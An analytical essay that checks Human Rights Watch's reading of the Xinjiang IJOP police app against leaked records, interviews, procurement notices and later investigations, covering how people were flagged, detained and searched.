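An official's screen would also look much the same whether a one-line rule or an elaborate statistical model had picked the person out, because the official needs only a name, a category and a task. Human Rights Watch's inference is therefore reasonable for alerts that show the conditions that triggered them, but weak for the system as a whole. Leaked records, such as the list of detainees that the organization described in December 2020, allow a more direct test.

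## What evidence from outside the app supports or corrects the findings?

In its 2019 report, HRW compared the app's code with interviews, government documents and a technical article. Leaked police records have since provided some evidence about what could not be learned from the app, such as how the central system chose people and what happened to them afterwards.

### Evidence that HRW had in 2019

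Human Rights Watch (HRW) quoted former Xinjiang residents whom it had interviewed between March and June 2018 for an earlier report. The interviews took place about a year before HRW published its findings from the code, so the residents cannot have repeated details from those findings. But HRW already had the app when it did the interviews, and it may have chosen the quotes that best fitted the code.

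The app has an alert for mismatches between a phone and its registered owner, and the account of Aylin, a student abroad whose name HRW changed, is consistent with it. She described a call in which an official asked her mother how long she had had her phone number. When her mother answered 11 years, the official accused her of lying and said it was seven. Her mother then got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later, the authorities detained her mother and the son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin. However, Aylin probably heard most of this second-hand, and the police could have traced the call without the IJOP.

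Another woman, Inzhu, said the authorities found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them phones in the country where he lived came with it installed, and she sent a receipt for the phone. Soon afterwards, the authorities took him to a political education camp. Her account supports HRW's view that officials treated WhatsApp as suspicious, but they found it by checking the phone, and nothing in her account suggests an IJOP alert.

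Alim's account is more relevant to the central system. After several weeks in police detention, he moved around freely for a week, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him, "They update the list every day." This fits the app's alerts about "matched" people, which would depend on an up-to-date list on a server. Another former detainee, Nur, said the family's identity cards had set off checkpoint machines ever since the detention, which fits the app's many categories for relatives.

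HRW cited documents from people with no connection to its copy of the app. For example, the app's screen for matched people mentions "data doors". Human Rights Watch (2019) found the full name, "three-dimensional portrait and integrated data doors", in procurement documents, including a February 2017 notice about police checkpoints in Hotan. The police were therefore buying equipment that the app names. HRW also printed a photograph of a data door at a mosque in Urumqi. Its claim that the doors secretly record the identifying numbers of people's phones seems to rest mainly on the data fields in the app's alerts.

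Regional television reported in July 2016 that some petrol stations were starting to register drivers by name. This explains how the IJOP could compare a car's owner with the person buying the fuel. In February 2018, a village work team in Tekes County posted an account of a demonstration in which a Party secretary chose a household and a vehicle at random, and a technician brought up their locations. The post supports HRW's reading that the system tracks movement, although the secretary was showing it off to a superior.

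The article by CETC-linked and police researchers on electricity use dates from March 2017, eight months before the version of the app that HRW examined. It concerns threats to public order, so Cure53's suggestion that the electricity form might be for finding cannabis farms is less plausible as a full explanation. But the article is research and doesn't establish that the IJOP used the method it describes.

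The best outside support concerns Operation 913, which HRW interpreted from the code as a crackdown on phone content. In August 2018 the Financial Times quoted a Kashgar resident who said many people were in prison for "913" crimes, meaning forbidden digital content on their phones. The number has no obvious meaning, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Did the flags lead to detention?

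Only outside records can show whether flags led to detention. The most detailed is a spreadsheet that Human Rights Watch (2020) calls the Aksu List. An anonymous source in Xinjiang gave it to Radio Free Asia in late 2018, and Radio Free Asia gave it to HRW in August 2020. The spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", names more than 2,000 people whom the authorities detained in part of Aksu prefecture. It has columns for each person's date of detention, the batch in which the IJOP picked them out, and a brief reason.

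Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 people on the list as close relatives. HRW also called a foreign number in the entry for a woman it calls Ms T, and her sister answered. According to the entry, the IJOP flagged Ms T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from that number in March 2017. Other checks gave weaker results. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched a court blacklist, and HRW searched for court verdicts on 20 people but found none. The list reached Radio Free Asia before HRW published its analysis of the app, so a forger could not have copied the reasons for flagging people from that analysis.

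The table below compares the app's categories with the reasons on the list, as HRW summarised them.

| In the app | On the Aksu List |
|---|---|
| Phone, identity card or vehicle off-grid | Repeatedly switched off a phone; went missing for periods |
| Person does not match phone or identity card | Used a phone number or identity card registered to someone else |
| Linked to people abroad | Received calls from a foreign number |
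| Hajj without state authorisation; more children than allowed | The same two reasons |
| 51 network tools, including Skype, Payeco, L2TP and VPNs | The same four examples, plus Zapya and imo |
| Abnormal electricity use; seldom uses the front door | Neither appears |
| No matching person type | Born in or after the 1980s; "generally untrustworthy"; did not pay rent on land |

HRW and Cure53 did not find the 26 "sensitive" countries in the app, but Ms T's entry shows that the IJOP flagged people for links to such countries, so the list was probably on the server. The app only required officials to record Skype, so the Aksu List also strengthens the case that they treated it as suspicious. The 51 tools listed in the app do not include Zapya, a file-sharing app that HRW singles out in its summary, so the app gives an incomplete list of the software that could get someone detained.

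Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, and they did not accuse any of these people of violence. About four in five of them were detained because of a link to someone else, such as a relative who had shared forbidden material. This supports HRW's conclusion that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal. It is much stronger evidence than HRW's count of the word "terrorism" in the app.

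Everyone on the list had been detained, so it cannot show how many flagged people stayed free. Some of the reasons for detention are unlikely to have come from sensors. For instance, the authorities detained one man for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. The reasons probably combine the system's flags with what officials already knew or learned by asking.

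In mid-2019, HRW also spoke to an official who had carried out IJOP tasks. The official said local arrest quotas had led officials to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, officials rarely marked anyone as suspicious. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, then fill in the form as soon as he said yes. The app's forms are therefore good evidence of what officials had to report, but the answers they sent back may have been very unreliable.

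The 2020 release also includes screenshots that a Xinjiang official took of the app in use. They show real data and alerts waiting for investigation, neither of which HRW's own copy had ever displayed. The screenshots are much better evidence of official use than one witness's recognition of the screens, though HRW doesn't say which version of the app they show.

A flag from the IJOP did not always lead to a camp, but a person whom the police had cleared could remain under surveillance. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) describes a leaked Urumqi police database of 52 gigabytes and nearly 250 million rows. In one police report, officers recorded that the IJOP had ordered them to investigate a WeChat group whose members were discussing free travel. They rounded up one Uyghur man, who had never heard of the group, and wrote that they had no suspicion of him. They still confiscated his phone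 and had the community monitor him.

*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, gives the largest figure. According to leaked documents it cites, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017, and most of them were detained. Kang also interviewed Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist whom the IJOP flagged in February 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought it was a mistake until he found her name in the system, and the police then took her to a camp.

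### How did the central system choose people?

The China Cables, a set of Communist Party documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in November 2019, include four bulletins about the IJOP. Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, signed them in June 2017. According to ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs ‘One by One’ for Using a Mobile App*, one bulletin contains a count of more than 1.8 million Uyghurs who used the mobile app Zapya, including nearly 4,000 "unauthorized imams". Officials were to investigate users "one by one" and send anyone they could not clear to "concentrated training". A computer can find these imams just by comparing a list of Zapya users with a list of unauthorized imams, which fits HRW's view that much of the IJOP worked by simple rules.

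The bulletins also show how much work the system left to people. In Inkyfada's English translation, *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), senior officials receive orders to personally supervise the feedback on "problematic people and clues". The app divides work between the system and people in the same way.

Kang's investigation gives more detail on what happened between someone being flagged and being detained. It drew on interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers, and on a leaked copy of software by Landasoft, a Shanghai surveillance company. The Independent reported that the Associated Press also had more than 20,000 internal Landasoft emails. The software gave people tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned the tagged people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. Scores often started at 100, with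 points deducted for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

This kind of score is more complicated than a single if-then rule because several minor deductions can add up to a high risk, but a clerk could still work it out on paper. The evidence therefore supports HRW's reading fairly well for individual flags, although the decision to detain someone could also depend on a score, an interview and a local quota.

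Not all of this evidence clearly concerns the IJOP itself. Kang writes that Landasoft's software powered the platform, whereas the procurement notices name a CETC subsidiary as the supplier. Both could be true if CETC was the main contractor and Landasoft supplied the analysis software. But The Intercept describes the Urumqi database as the product of a Landasoft reporting tool and treats the IJOP as a separate system that sent orders to the police. Some of the tags and scores may therefore belong to a related system that used the IJOP's data.

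These records also qualify HRW's observation that, apart from some religious activities, most of the behaviour the app treated as problematic was ethnically and religiously neutral. The Urumqi database has a marker that groups Uyghurs with terrorists and former convicts, but no marker for Han Chinese. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) lists signs of ethnic identity among the IJOP's triggers. An official could therefore fill in a neutral-looking form about someone the authorities had singled out partly for being Uyghur.

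A set of work instructions for IJOP staff offers some further support. According to the Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Integrated Operating Platform Work Instructions*, the document covers how the platform passes information between offices and categorises people, including students abroad and citizens of Kazakhstan. Its origin is hard to establish because somebody had uploaded it to a website of sample texts for junior officials, but the Project notes that a 2019 report from Nilka County describes similar practices.

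### Was it predictive policing?

Some critics object to the label "predictive policing", which journalists often applied to the IJOP after the leaks. In a Financial Times column, Yang (2019) argued that there was no evidence so far that the IJOP used artificial intelligence to make decisions about individuals. She reasoned that a government that does not mind detaining innocent people has little need for an accurate model. Yang quoted Edward Schwarck, a doctoral student at Oxford researching Chinese public security, who thought the label distracted from what he called "a form of social engineering".

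This is a fair objection to some of the coverage, but it hardly contradicts HRW's analysis of the app. HRW had itself doubted the authorities' claims about the system, and in 2020 Wang called predictive policing platforms "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression. HRW did describe the technology as "turbocharging" that repression, but a crude system can intensify repression if it produces enough names.

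Darren Byler, an anthropologist who reviewed the Urumqi files for The Intercept, thought the police were using more machine learning than earlier reports had suggested. He pointed to 935 facial recognition checks in one week in a single precinct, and to growing numbers of alerts from the IJOP. One precinct received 40 alerts in 2018. Facial recognition uses machine learning, but it identifies a person at a checkpoint and does not explain why that person was on a list. More alerts could come from simple rules applied to more data. Byler's evidence does not show that the IJOP had learned to predict who was dangerous.

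The Intercept also published a police app screenshot that supports HRW's reading of the "matched" screens. It shows a face with a 95.58 percent match and a label for "backflow prevention", the policy HRW called "anti-reflux". The instruction is to arrest the person immediately if the identity is correct, and otherwise to collect information. So two of the three orders HRW found in the IJOP app's code appeared on a working police phone, although probably in a different app.

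### Phone searches and BXAQ

HRW could not tell from the app how the IJOP identified someone as a target of Operation 913. The Urumqi files suggest that it may have used data from phone checks. Police at checkpoints plugged people's phones into devices called "anti-terrorism swords", which copied messages and contacts and looked for forbidden files. The police then added the data to the IJOP. In one week of April 2018, they checked 2,057 people's phones in a neighbourhood of about 30,000 people.

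BXAQ, the app that police installed on foreigners' phones at a border crossing, did a similar job. Cure53's March 2019 analysis found that BXAQ collected contacts, calendar entries, text messages and a list of installed apps, then sent them to a local police server. The app also calculated a short code, called a hash, from each file on the memory card and checked it against a stored list. Cure53 called the IJOP app, which does no scanning, the least similar of the three police apps it compared.

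The difference also affected how much Cure53 could prove. BXAQ did its scanning on the phone, so the team could run it and inspect the file of captured data. The IJOP app's equivalent analysis happened on servers the team could not see. Even with BXAQ, Cure53 could read the hashes but could not identify the files they stood for.

In a later analysis of the Urumqi database, Human Rights Watch (2023) found that more than 1,000 different files on about 1,400 residents' phones matched a police master list. Some 57 percent of these files appeared to be common Islamic religious material, including readings from the Quran. This suggests that officials could have very broadly applied labels such as "violent terrorism audio-visuals", a menu option in the IJOP app.

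### Replies from China

CETC and HBFEC did not answer HRW's letter about the app before publication. CETC also did not reply in 2020 when HRW asked about a procurement document for an IJOP in Yinchuan, a city outside Xinjiang. Landasoft did not reply to The Intercept or the Associated Press. The suppliers therefore neither confirmed nor disputed the technical findings in response to these inquiries.

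The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the camps were vocational training centres for preventing terrorism. Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) reports that James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating Chinese government documents, had judged the papers "very authentic" because they followed the official templates exactly. The denial also does not explain why Chinese police and local governments had published notices about the IJOP.

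In 2025 the Xinjiang government responded differently, telling the Associated Press that it used surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respected people's privacy and did not target any ethnic group. It also denied that there were any "large-scale human rights violations". The statements Kang quotes acknowledge the surveillance in general terms but do not explain how the IJOP chose people or why so many were detained.
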